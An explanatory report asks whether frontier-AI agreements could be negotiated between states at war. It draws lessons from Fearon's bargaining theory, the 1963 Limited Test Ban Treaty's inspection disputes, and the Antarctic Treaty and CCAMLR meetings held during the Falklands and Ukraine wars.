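# Can international AI agreements be negotiated while would-be signatories are at war?

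## What counts as negotiating during a war

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few countries can build them, and the United States and China lead. Governments and researchers have proposed many kinds of international agreement on frontier AI, from emergency telephone lines to a halt on training more powerful systems. Most of these need the consent of states that distrust one another, and some need the consent of states that are fighting each other or each other's partners.

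Enemies have signed new treaties and kept older ones going during wars, but they have also let many collapse. This record is easy to misread because "during a war" covers very different situations. For example, a prisoner exchange between two armies at the front is weak evidence about whether two rivals at peace could cap their AI programmes.

### How directly the parties are fighting

A belligerent is a state whose armed forces are fighting in a given war. In a direct war, the parties to an agreement are fighting each other with their own forces, as Russia and Ukraine are now. At talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, the two still agreed on a large exchange of prisoners of war, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026), though they made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees.

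In a proxy war, a state arms or funds a side that is fighting its rival, or two rivals back opposite sides. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, but the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, while American forces were fighting in Vietnam. Armed rivalry without fighting is a looser relationship, in which each state builds forces with the other in mind but neither attacks. The United States and China have this relationship today.

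The war in Ukraine affects AI diplomacy more than any other war in December 2026. It shows no sign of ending. On 6 December France, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were still calling on Russia for an immediate ceasefire (RBC, *Франция, Эстония, Латвия и Литва призвали Россию к немедленному прекращению огня*, 2026). The United States is not a belligerent there, but it takes part in the peace talks and has armed Ukraine, whose president plans to ask the new Congress for more military aid in January, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year* (2026). The United States has also fought Iran directly, alongside Israel. China is not a belligerent in either war, and although it is a rival of the United States, the two are not at war with each other. Western governments accuse China of supplying parts for Russian weapons and it denies arming Russia, so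 whether Ukraine is also a proxy war between Washington and Beijing depends on whose account one accepts.

### Opening talks, signing, and keeping a treaty alive

Getting enemies to meet is a small achievement. Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026) reports that Davyd Arakhamia, a member of the Ukrainian delegation, told reporters after the Abu Dhabi round that the talks could produce a resolution before the end of the year. In early December, European, Ukrainian and American officials were still aligning their positions for the next round (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). Days later, the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round in 2026. States can also open talks without wanting a deal, to gain time, cover or sympathy. Diplomats call this insincere negotiation, and it can look the same as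 sincere negotiation from outside.

Signing is harder, because each party has to accept particular terms and defend them at home. Keeping an existing agreement in force is different again. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the Antarctic Treaty while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and neither had to offer the other anything new. The same inertia that helps preserve an existing treaty makes a new one harder to conclude. The survival of old treaties through wars is therefore weaker evidence than one might hope for frontier AI, where most proposed agreements would have to be new.

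### What the agreement is about

Some agreements set rules for conducting a war, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of poison gas. Others are arms control agreements, in which states promise not to develop, build or hold certain weapons, or to limit how many they hold, in peace as well as in war. *A Guide to International Disarmament Law* treats a ban on using a weapon as conceptually distinct from arms control, even though nearly all global disarmament treaties also ban use. A third group of agreements deals with dangers that threaten both sides but that neither is directing at the other, such as an epidemic.

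Rules for conducting a war have no purpose until fighting starts. Limits on arms come under the most strain at that point, because states then want the weapons they gave up. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that states most need arms control during war or intense military competition, which is also when trust and coordination are hardest to find.

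States sometimes limit how they fight without negotiating. In the First World War, German troops carried a serrated bayonet that caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French soldiers would torture and kill any German found with one. According to CNAS, fear of reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war more than international disapproval does. Such tacit restraint does not always last. In the Second World War, the belligerents refrained from using gas throughout, but their early restraint over bombing cities broke down.

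The main proposals for AI fall into different groups:

- An incident hotline, over which governments could report an AI accident or explain an alarming event, is cooperation on a common danger, and the parties give up almost nothing to have one.
- Limits on military uses, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, belong mostly with the rules for conducting war.
- Caps or halts on frontier development belong with limits on arms, since each party gives up a capability that it could have used against the other.

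People can disagree about how to classify caps on AI. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI system would endanger every country will see a cap as cooperation against a common danger, but a general who expects the next model to win battles will not. Both can be right about the same model, because frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. CNAS concludes that this probably makes a ban on all military applications of AI infeasible, and that limits on specific uses have better prospects.

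### Why enemies have something to trade

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gives the classic answer. It argues that the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2019), because they share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on the arms race and reducing its risks, and limiting the violence if war comes.

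Even committed cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could cooperate on some subjects, as the political scientist Robert Jervis points out (Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*). Schelling and Halperin went further and argued that the two countries had common interests even in military policy, where most people expected to find the fewest. Their leading example was surprise attack. If striking first gives a large advantage, a peaceful state that believes war is coming may attack to avoid being attacked. Both states are safer if neither can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so each has a reason to care about the safety of its enemy's forces.

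Schelling and Halperin wrote mainly about potential enemies. Two states already at war can no longer avoid that war, but they can still keep it from growing. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 abstract, extends the argument to such states by describing even war as "nonzero-sum", meaning that one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. Schelling (2005), in an essay first published in 1960, likewise wanted potential enemies to collaborate on reducing a war's scope and violence as well as its likelihood.

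There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on common interest. Jervis notes that if wars come mainly from aggressive states rather than mutual fear, reassuring the other side may invite the attack it is meant to prevent. He also attributes the breakthroughs in arms control at the end of the Cold War more to political change inside the Soviet Union than to treaty design. States also bargain over arms for selfish reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several of them together in the ABM Treaty. A state seeking advantage may still sign and keep a useful agreement, but it will choose terms that burden its rival more.

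### What stands in the way

Wars are costly, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, yet they so often fail to reach one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the standard treatment of this problem. It finds two main reasons why rational governments miss such a settlement.

One obstacle to agreement is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and gains by exaggerating or hiding it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders badly underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by saying its forces were good, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely. Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, has the same problem, because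 an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show the rival where to strike.

The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because each side expects the other to break it when that becomes advantageous. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation elsewhere, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

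To put the same point in numbers, suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, and A's share is *x*. A wins a war with probability *f* if it strikes first and *s* if B does. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A will keep the peace only if *x* is greater than *f − a*, and B only if *x* is less than *s + b*. A stable division therefore exists only when the advantage of striking first, *f − s*, is smaller than the combined cost of war, *a + b*. If war costs each side 0.1, and A's odds are 55% striking first and 45% otherwise, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 is stable. If the odds are 65% and 35%, no division is stable, although both states would still prefer many of them to war. Fearon doubts that cases this extreme are common, and thinks that first-strike advantages usually just narrow the range of possible deals.

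A rival's growing power does similar damage, and this problem matters more for AI. Suppose A's chance of winning is *p* today and will rise to *q* next year and stay there. A cannot commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. In Fearon's model, B attacks now, even if A offers it everything this year, whenever *dq − p* exceeds *b*(1 − *d*)², where *d* is the weight B gives to next year relative to this one and *b* is again B's cost of war. If *d* is 0.9, *p* is 50%, and war costs B the equivalent of two full years of the whole stake, B will tolerate a rise in A's chance of winning to 57% but will fight to prevent a rise to 60%. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

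*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both obstacles to a race for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. It argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a serious risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops such AI. The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how sudden and large a military advantage AI would bring.

Fearon also considers stakes that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne, as a cause of war, but finds this explanation less persuasive. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems.

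This theory explains why wars start, so it needs some care when applied to agreements made during one. Months of fighting reveal much about each army's strength, so private information probably matters less as a war goes on, but the commitment problem does not fade in the same way. It may help to explain why Russia and Ukraine could agree on prisoners but not on a ceasefire. An exchange is over once both sides have handed over their prisoners, while a ceasefire gives either side time to rearm. A cap on AI development resembles a ceasefire because it is useful only if the parties keep to it year after year.

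### What happens to treaties when war breaks out

A state at war keeps its full capacity to conclude treaties, according to Article 8 of the *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law. The Commission's last rapporteur on the subject lists armistices, prisoner exchanges and safe passage for enemy personnel as the usual agreements (Caflisch, *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*). Belligerents may need a neutral state to act as go-between, but their agreements bind them like any other treaty.

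It is less clear how war affects treaties already in force. In 1817 a British admiralty judge held that the first hostility dissolves them. Later courts distinguished between kinds of treaties, and in 1929 the US Supreme Court thought that boundary treaties survive war while treaties of alliance do not. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main treaty about treaties, leaves open any question that arises from an outbreak of hostilities.

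Under the Commission's draft Article 3, war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, either between belligerents or between a belligerent and an outside state, such as a government that only arms one side. The Commission deliberately did not adopt a presumption that treaties continue. A lawyer has to look first for a clause in the treaty about war, then interpret the text in the ordinary way, and then weigh the treaty's subject and number of parties against the scale and length of the war. An annex lists twelve types of treaty whose subject implies that they continue at least in part, including treaties on the law of armed conflict and on protecting the environment. Arms control is not on the list, so a treaty capping frontier AI would not benefit from that implication unless it had enough parties to count as a "multilateral law-making" treaty, which is listed.

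The articles also let a state defending itself suspend a treaty that gets in the way of its defence, but they bar an aggressor from dropping one if it would benefit from doing so. A government that wants out of a treaty has to notify the other parties, who can object. The articles are not themselves a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in 2011, and governments had concluded no convention based on them when the United Nations' *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2015) was last updated.

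It is safest for an AI agreement to state what happens in a war, a practice that the International Law Commission thought worth encouraging. If the agreement doesn't say, it can be read as not restricting what states do in wartime. A draft report by the International Law Commission (2011) quotes a 1963 opinion by the US Defense Department's general counsel on the new nuclear test ban treaty. He reasoned that treaties outlawing a weapon in wartime normally do so explicitly, and that this one had no such wording, so it did not forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war.

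## The test ban treaty of 1963

The treaty the Pentagon's lawyer was interpreting bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It is usually called the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty because it leaves underground tests legal.

The three countries were not at war with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close in October 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba over the Soviet nuclear missiles there, but both governments backed away. The treaty is therefore evidence that rivals can agree soon after nearly going to war, but much weaker evidence that countries can agree while their armies are fighting.

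### Five years of talks before Cuba

The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. One American test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 8. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and alarm about testing spread around the world.

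The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on the United States and Britain to follow. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists should study whether violations could be detected. A Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and compared four methods of detection: sampling the air for radioactive debris, and recording sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. The experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, well under half the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection of the site.

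Encouraged by the report, Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing the day after the experts finished it. The three powers hurried through some last tests and opened negotiations on 31 October 1958. The moratorium that began that autumn lasted almost three years, even though it had no treaty or inspectors.

The talks went badly almost from the start. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data from their own underground tests showed explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators called this a diversion. They were right to doubt the numbers. Burr and Montford explain that a US Air Force office had badly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that its work was so secret that nobody found the error for years.

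Outside crises did more damage. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, which would be halted temporarily. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of finishing the deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared. The existing testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Moscow announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, Kennedy ordered underground tests days later, and American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

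According to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin later said that his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons development. In 1958, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had already advised the White House that a ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages. A pause that preserves one side's lead gives the other a continuing reason to end it, and either side could leave this one without penalty.

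### How many inspections?

Nobody disputed that a country could detect most atmospheric tests from outside its rival's borders. But an underground test might show up only as a tremor that looked like an earthquake. The United States wanted on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event. The Soviet Union regarded more than a token number of visits as spying.

| Date | American position, visits per year | Soviet position, visits per year |
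|---|---|---|
| 1960 to mid-1961 | about 20 | usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | comprehensive ban with inspections still preferred | none |

The figure of 20 inspections came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among those 100 tremors and inspectors had chosen where to go at random, 20 visits would have had about a 90% chance of reaching at least one test site, seven visits 53%, and three visits 27%. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so they would probably have done better, although reaching the right place did not guarantee finding proof.

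The Cuban missile crisis brought the two sides closer. On 28 October 1962, in the message that ended the crisis, Kennedy told Khrushchev that "the great effort for a nuclear test ban" should have priority. On 19 December Khrushchev renewed the offer of two or three inspections a year that he had withdrawn in 1961. He thought he was accepting an American proposal. Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, and the Soviet side believed afterwards that Washington would settle for two to four inspections.

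Dean insisted he had said eight to ten inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) explained that even this was far fewer than the United States had earlier demanded, and that he had hoped for an "equivalent motion" from Moscow. Khrushchev replied that inspections were unnecessary and that he had conceded a few only to get an agreement. Each leader believed he had already made a concession and was waiting for the other to make one.

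By March 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. The two governments could not settle a difference of two or three visits, even though they had just risked nuclear war, because the visits mattered for reasons other than catching tests. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is a very pure example of Fearon's private information problem. The suspicion of spying also had some basis. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, though Kennedy promised Khrushchev that he would not use it to gather other intelligence.

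### Leaving out the hard part

The solution was to ban only the tests that each side could detect for itself. The United States had proposed versions of this since 1959, when Khrushchev called it a "dishonest deal". By the summer of 1962 Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, saw no point in negotiating the number of inspections with the Soviet government, which kept refusing them all. On 27 August the United States and Britain proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, with no inspections, as an alternative to a full ban.

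Khrushchev held out for months. Earlier Soviet proposals for a partial ban had included a moratorium on underground tests, which the West could not have verified, but he dropped that condition in early July 1963. Secret correspondence had helped thaw relations, and so had Kennedy's June speech at American University, in which he called for an easing of the Cold War and announced new talks in Moscow.

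The talks opened on 15 July and took ten days. Khrushchev began by withdrawing even his offer of two or three inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw "obviously no use arguing", according to the cable in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and turned to the partial ban. On 17 July the Americans gave up a clause permitting peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviet side accepted a clause allowing countries to withdraw from the treaty.

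Moscow also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pressed for it repeatedly but eventually agreed that the test ban would not depend on it. Making progress on one issue depend on another is known as linkage. Harriman in turn played down a proposal to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons when the Soviets showed no interest. Keeping negotiations separate in this way, known as compartmentalisation, had become American policy in 1959, when Washington stopped tying a test ban to general disarmament.

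Each party checked compliance from outside the other's territory, using its own instruments, such as seismometers and aircraft that sampled the air for debris. This kind of verification later became known as national technical means. It suited the Soviet Union because no inspectors had to enter the country. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it too, on condition that the United States improved its detection equipment, kept up a vigorous underground test programme and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. Their consent mattered because the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty if they testified against it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October.

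### What the exemption cost

The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons laboratories, began preparing higher-yield underground tests in August 1963, the month the treaty was signed. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* points out that testing continued underground for three more decades. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force.

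Each party gave up a way of testing weapons. The burden was heavier for the Soviet Union, which had carried out only two underground tests by 1962, compared with 89 by the United States, so its weapons designers had more to learn. Underground tests also cost more than the tests the treaty banned. But both countries could go on improving their weapons, whereas caps on frontier AI would require parties to stop at their current level.

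The treaty benefited public health by ending atmospheric testing by the countries that had done nearly all of it. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that the treaty also prohibits underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border.

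### Why 1963?

The 1963 treaty follows a draft from two months before the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 Khrushchev (1962) wrote that he preferred a full ban but was ready to take "a step toward the Western powers" if they were not prepared for one. Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, replied that a ban in three environments was "within striking distance" and proposed to have it ready by 1 January 1963. The popular explanation is that the crisis frightened both leaders into a deal, and their letters and the return of the Soviet inspection offer in December support it up to a point.

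Khrushchev's fear of nuclear war also long predated the Cuban missile crisis. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) uses Soviet archives to date it to the end of 1955, around the time of the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb test. He still provoked confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. The near-war probably made both leaders more eager to show progress, but in the spring of 1963 the inspection dispute was no closer to being resolved than before the crisis.

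Public alarm at fallout explains what the treaty banned better than it explains why agreement came in 1963, because the alarm had been strong since 1954, through years of failed talks. It did push American presidents towards some kind of ban, often because they were concerned about their country's image. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". At a White House meeting in April 1962, according to the minutes, everyone except Kennedy seemed to think that radiation in milk was "no real problem". The treaty moved the explosions underground, which met the public's main complaint without stopping the weapons programmes, and its popularity helped it in the Senate.

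Another argument is that the arsenals had matured. Bethe told the State Department in 1958 that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield", and by the end of 1962 the Soviet Union had finished a huge test series that included a 50-megaton explosion. But in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs were still arguing that American superiority required tests "in all environments". The fact that both countries had a substitute for the banned tests seems to have mattered more, because it meant neither had to decide whether its arsenal was good enough.

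China was close to building a bomb. Kennedy saw a test ban as a way to stop or isolate the Chinese programme, and his advisers also considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations against it, according to the National Security Archive (2001). He told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about acting together. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) recounts that Khrushchev would not admit to being worried and argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. The Soviet government was more anxious about nuclear weapons in West German hands.

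Harriman came to think that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to help him in a different quarrel with Beijing, over who led the communist world. If most countries signed and China refused, China would look like the enemy of a popular cause. This was one diplomat's inference, but it fits the timing well, because Soviet and Chinese delegations were arguing bitterly in Moscow during the same weeks as the test ban talks. Washington and Moscow could both use the treaty against China without agreeing on what to do about its bomb program.

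None of these explanations is enough alone. Undemanding terms had been available since August 1962, and most plausibly the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and the break with China made Khrushchev willing to accept them.

### France and China refuse

The original Soviet draft listed France as a founding party, which would have let France hold up the treaty. Harriman persuaded Khrushchev to drop this. France announced on 29 July 1963 that it would not join, even though Kennedy and Macmillan had offered to help its nuclear programme. China refused two days later and called the treaty "a big fraud". Chinese experts had advised their government that the three powers had already done enough atmospheric testing and could keep expanding their arsenals through underground tests, so the ban would mainly protect their monopoly. Bethe had told Washington something close to the first half of that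 argument.

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, a little over a year after the treaty came into force, and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests up to 1980. France conducted 50 such tests in the South Pacific. The treaty failed to stop the next country from becoming a nuclear power. Some of Kennedy's advisers had expected this, since a determined country could test underground or refuse to sign.

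The three founders kept to the ban anyway. They could safely do so because their arsenals were far larger than those of France and China and they could answer any new weapon with underground tests. More than 100 other countries joined. Unlike the 1958 moratorium, which collapsed during a crisis over Berlin, the treaty stayed in force through the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

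## Antarctica during the Falklands and Ukraine wars

Before they agreed to the 1963 treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. They and nine other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, which also forbids other military activity there. It is a harder test of how war affects an agreement than the 1963 treaty, because pairs of its members have since fought each other directly. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands from 2 April to 14 June 1982, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. All four governments kept sending delegates to the same Antarctic meetings.

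### The bargain of 1959

Seven of the twelve signatories claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The other five made no claims and recognised none. Argentina's claim lies entirely inside Britain's, and Chile's overlaps both. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013) describes the overlaps as a potential cause of trouble. They had led to a confrontation in 1952, when Argentines fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula.

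The Antarctic Treaty did not settle the territorial claims. Under Article IV, a country that joins neither gives up its own claim nor accepts anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one. In *The Evolution of the Antarctic Treaty System*, Scully, who dealt with polar affairs at the US State Department, calls this an agreement to disagree.

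Once the parties had set aside their sovereignty disputes, they could agree on much else. The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60° south, though soldiers and military equipment may support research. Each country with full voting rights can send observers to any station at any time, and they may also inspect ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. The same countries meet regularly to adopt further measures by consensus, which requires only that no government formally objects, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. A single country can therefore block a new rule but cannot repeal an existing one.

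The twelve future signatories had already tried these arrangements during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. All of them worked in Antarctica on an informal understanding that their stations would not affect anyone's territorial claim. Scientists wanted to carry on afterwards, and Scully counts their pressure among the main reasons for the treaty. By 1959 governments were largely deciding whether to turn an existing practice into law.

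The superpowers gave up little by signing the treaty. Neither had claimed territory in Antarctica, and Article IV protected any basis they had for doing so later. Neither needed Antarctic bases for a war with the other, and each gained some assurance that its rival would not build them. These low stakes also made inspections easier to accept. In the test ban talks, the Soviet government haggled over a handful of visits a year. It accepted an unlimited number in Antarctica because inspectors there would see only scientists, huts and ice.

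### Fighting just outside the treaty area

The Falklands lie more than 800 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary, so the treaty did not restrict what either side did there. But the war also reached Southern Thule, a British-claimed island about 60 kilometres north of the boundary. Argentina had kept a supposedly scientific base there since late 1976, as History News Network's *National Archives* recounts. British forces removed it on 20 June 1982. That April, Argentine troops had captured South Georgia and taken British Antarctic Survey staff prisoner before Britain recaptured the island.

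Britain decided early in the Falklands War to keep the Antarctic Treaty separate from the dispute. On 7 April 1982, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give its Antarctic territory extra protection. A defence minister replied that the treaty prohibited military measures there and bound Argentina too, according to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary proceedings. The next day, the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that inspections supported the conclusion that Argentina was observing the treaty (Hansard, 1982). The inspections must have taken place before the war, but Pym was still vouching for Argentina's compliance less than a week after it had invaded British territory, when he could easily have accused it of a violation.

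The British government also insisted that the Falklands and Antarctic disputes were legally separate. A Foreign Office minister said in Hansard on 23 April that the Falklands had no legal implications for Britain's claim in Antarctica. In *Falkland Islands*, a minute to a cabinet colleague, Pym reported his officials' view that recognising Argentina's claim to the Falklands would not strengthen its Antarctic claims. This compartmentalisation suited Britain, because a fight over the Antarctic Treaty would have put its own claim at risk and given its forces another area to defend.

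Officials did not take the treaty's survival for granted. A legal adviser at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) wrote a minute, *Antarctic Treaty*, on what a state of war with Argentina would do to the treaty, and it reached the prime minister's office on 30 April. In a telegram, *Falkland Islands*, the FCO asked its Washington embassy to raise with the Americans the possibility that Argentina might act against British personnel in the treaty area. Argentina took no such action.

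Some people wondered whether extending the Antarctic Treaty's area northwards could settle the Falklands dispute. The FCO's *Future of the Dependent Territories* (1983) said the idea had only "superficial attraction". Freezing sovereignty claims works where nobody lives permanently, but the Falklands had inhabitants with strong views about who should govern them.

### Enemies at a fisheries meeting

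The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. It grew out of the Antarctic Treaty and also works by consensus. Its area extends further north than the treaty's and includes the waters around South Georgia, where British and Argentine troops fought weeks before the commission's first meeting. The meeting opened in Hobart, Australia, on 25 May 1982, the day Argentine aircraft sank a British destroyer and a container ship carrying military supplies. It ended on 11 June, three days before the Argentine surrender.

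Argentina and Britain both attended the first meeting of the CCAMLR Commission while they were at war. The participant list in CCAMLR's *Rapport de la premiere reunion de la Commission* (1982) names six Argentines, led by Ambassador Juan Carlos Beltramino. Three of them came from the foreign ministry's "Antarctic and Malvinas Directorate", Malvinas being the Argentine name for the Falklands. John Heap, the head of the Foreign Office's polar section, led a British team of four. Argentina had signed the fisheries convention but had not yet joined it, and the delegates agreed that countries in this position could participate fully. Argentina deposited its ratification on 28 May, while British paratroopers were attacking its garrison at Goose Green.

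The meeting adopted rules of procedure, financial and staff regulations, and budgets for 1982 and 1983. Delegates could not agree on a quorum, so they dropped it. They also could not agree on a full headquarters agreement with Australia, so they approved an interim text. The meeting's report rarely identifies who took which side in a disagreement, and it records no statement about the war from Argentina or Britain. The Australian minister who opened the meeting came closest to mentioning the war when he praised the tradition of Antarctic cooperation in difficult times.

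Scientists from both countries also met from 7 to 11 June. One of the two British scientists, Richard Laws, directed the British Antarctic Survey, whose staff Argentine troops had captured two months earlier. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the First Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (1982), Argentina and Britain both described their national research, and all participants said their countries were willing to share data. They worked on a questionnaire about past catches and a common list of what fishing vessels should record.

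Holding these meetings at all was remarkable, but they required little of the governments involved. Governments had finished negotiating the convention in May 1980, two years before the war, and the commission did not adopt its first measures on fishing until 1984. Neither Britain nor Argentina gave up anything in Hobart that mattered to its armed forces or fishing fleet. Both returned for the second meeting, in August and September 1983 (CCAMLR, 1983).

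### The minerals talks

Mining was a more dangerous subject because it would make the frozen territorial claims worth money. In 1981, the countries with voting rights had agreed to negotiate mining rules urgently, before anyone found deposits worth extracting. The first session ran in Wellington from 14 to 25 June 1982, according to the library record for the final report of the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (1982). It began on the day Argentina surrendered, so it is evidence of how enemies behave just after a war rather than during one.

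Some at the White House doubted that the talks could succeed. Six days before they opened, Keating (1982) complained in a note, *Antarctic Minerals Regime*, that official papers were glossing over what would happen once mining was imminent. Keating thought the Falklands war and a dispute between Argentina and Chile over the Beagle Channel showed that national pride and economics stop countries from accepting claims that conflict with their own.

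Britain and Argentina still both took part in the Wellington session. Argentina submitted a paper on the legal nature of Antarctic ice, and Heap wrote up a discussion among delegates about protecting the environment. The host, New Zealand, had sided with Britain, breaking off diplomatic relations with Argentina and offering a frigate to free a British warship for other duties. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament on 5 July that the session had produced no agreement on exploiting oil or minerals. Delegates had agreed on a procedural framework and on further talks in January 1983.

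The talks on Antarctic mining took six years. The resulting treaty was adopted in June 1988 (Beck 1989, *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*). Britain and Argentina both joined the consensus on this substantial new treaty, although they did not restore diplomatic relations until 1990. But by 1988 they were no longer fighting, and nobody was ready to start mining.

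The convention never came into force, for reasons that had little to do with the Falklands. Australia decided in 1989 not to ratify it and sought full environmental protection instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*. This led to the 1991 Madrid Protocol, which bans mining. Argentina and Britain both signed it, nine years after their war.

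### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia and Ukraine both have full voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty and are members of CCAMLR. Their war has been far longer and bloodier than the Falklands War, and the other members have been less willing to ignore it. A former American polar official, writing for the Wilson Center in November 2022, describes the first two big meetings after the invasion.

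At the treaty meeting in Berlin in May 2022, Russia tried to keep other countries' criticism of the war out of the final report, which led to a long argument. Ukraine denounced the invasion again at the start of CCAMLR's meeting in Hobart that autumn, and many delegates left the room when it was Russia's turn to speak. Russia held up the meeting by trying to delete or soften the passages about the war, but in the end it did not object to the report. The members did not expel Russia, and it was unclear whether the convention allowed expulsion.

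The Hobart meeting also had to confirm Ukraine as chair for the next two years. Russia raised no objection, which may have been due less to goodwill than to a rule from 1982. Delegates in Hobart decided that year that the chair would pass from member to member in English alphabetical order. Ukraine's turn came in 2022, and Russia had no procedural way to prevent it. If members had needed to elect the chair by consensus, Russia could have blocked Ukraine.

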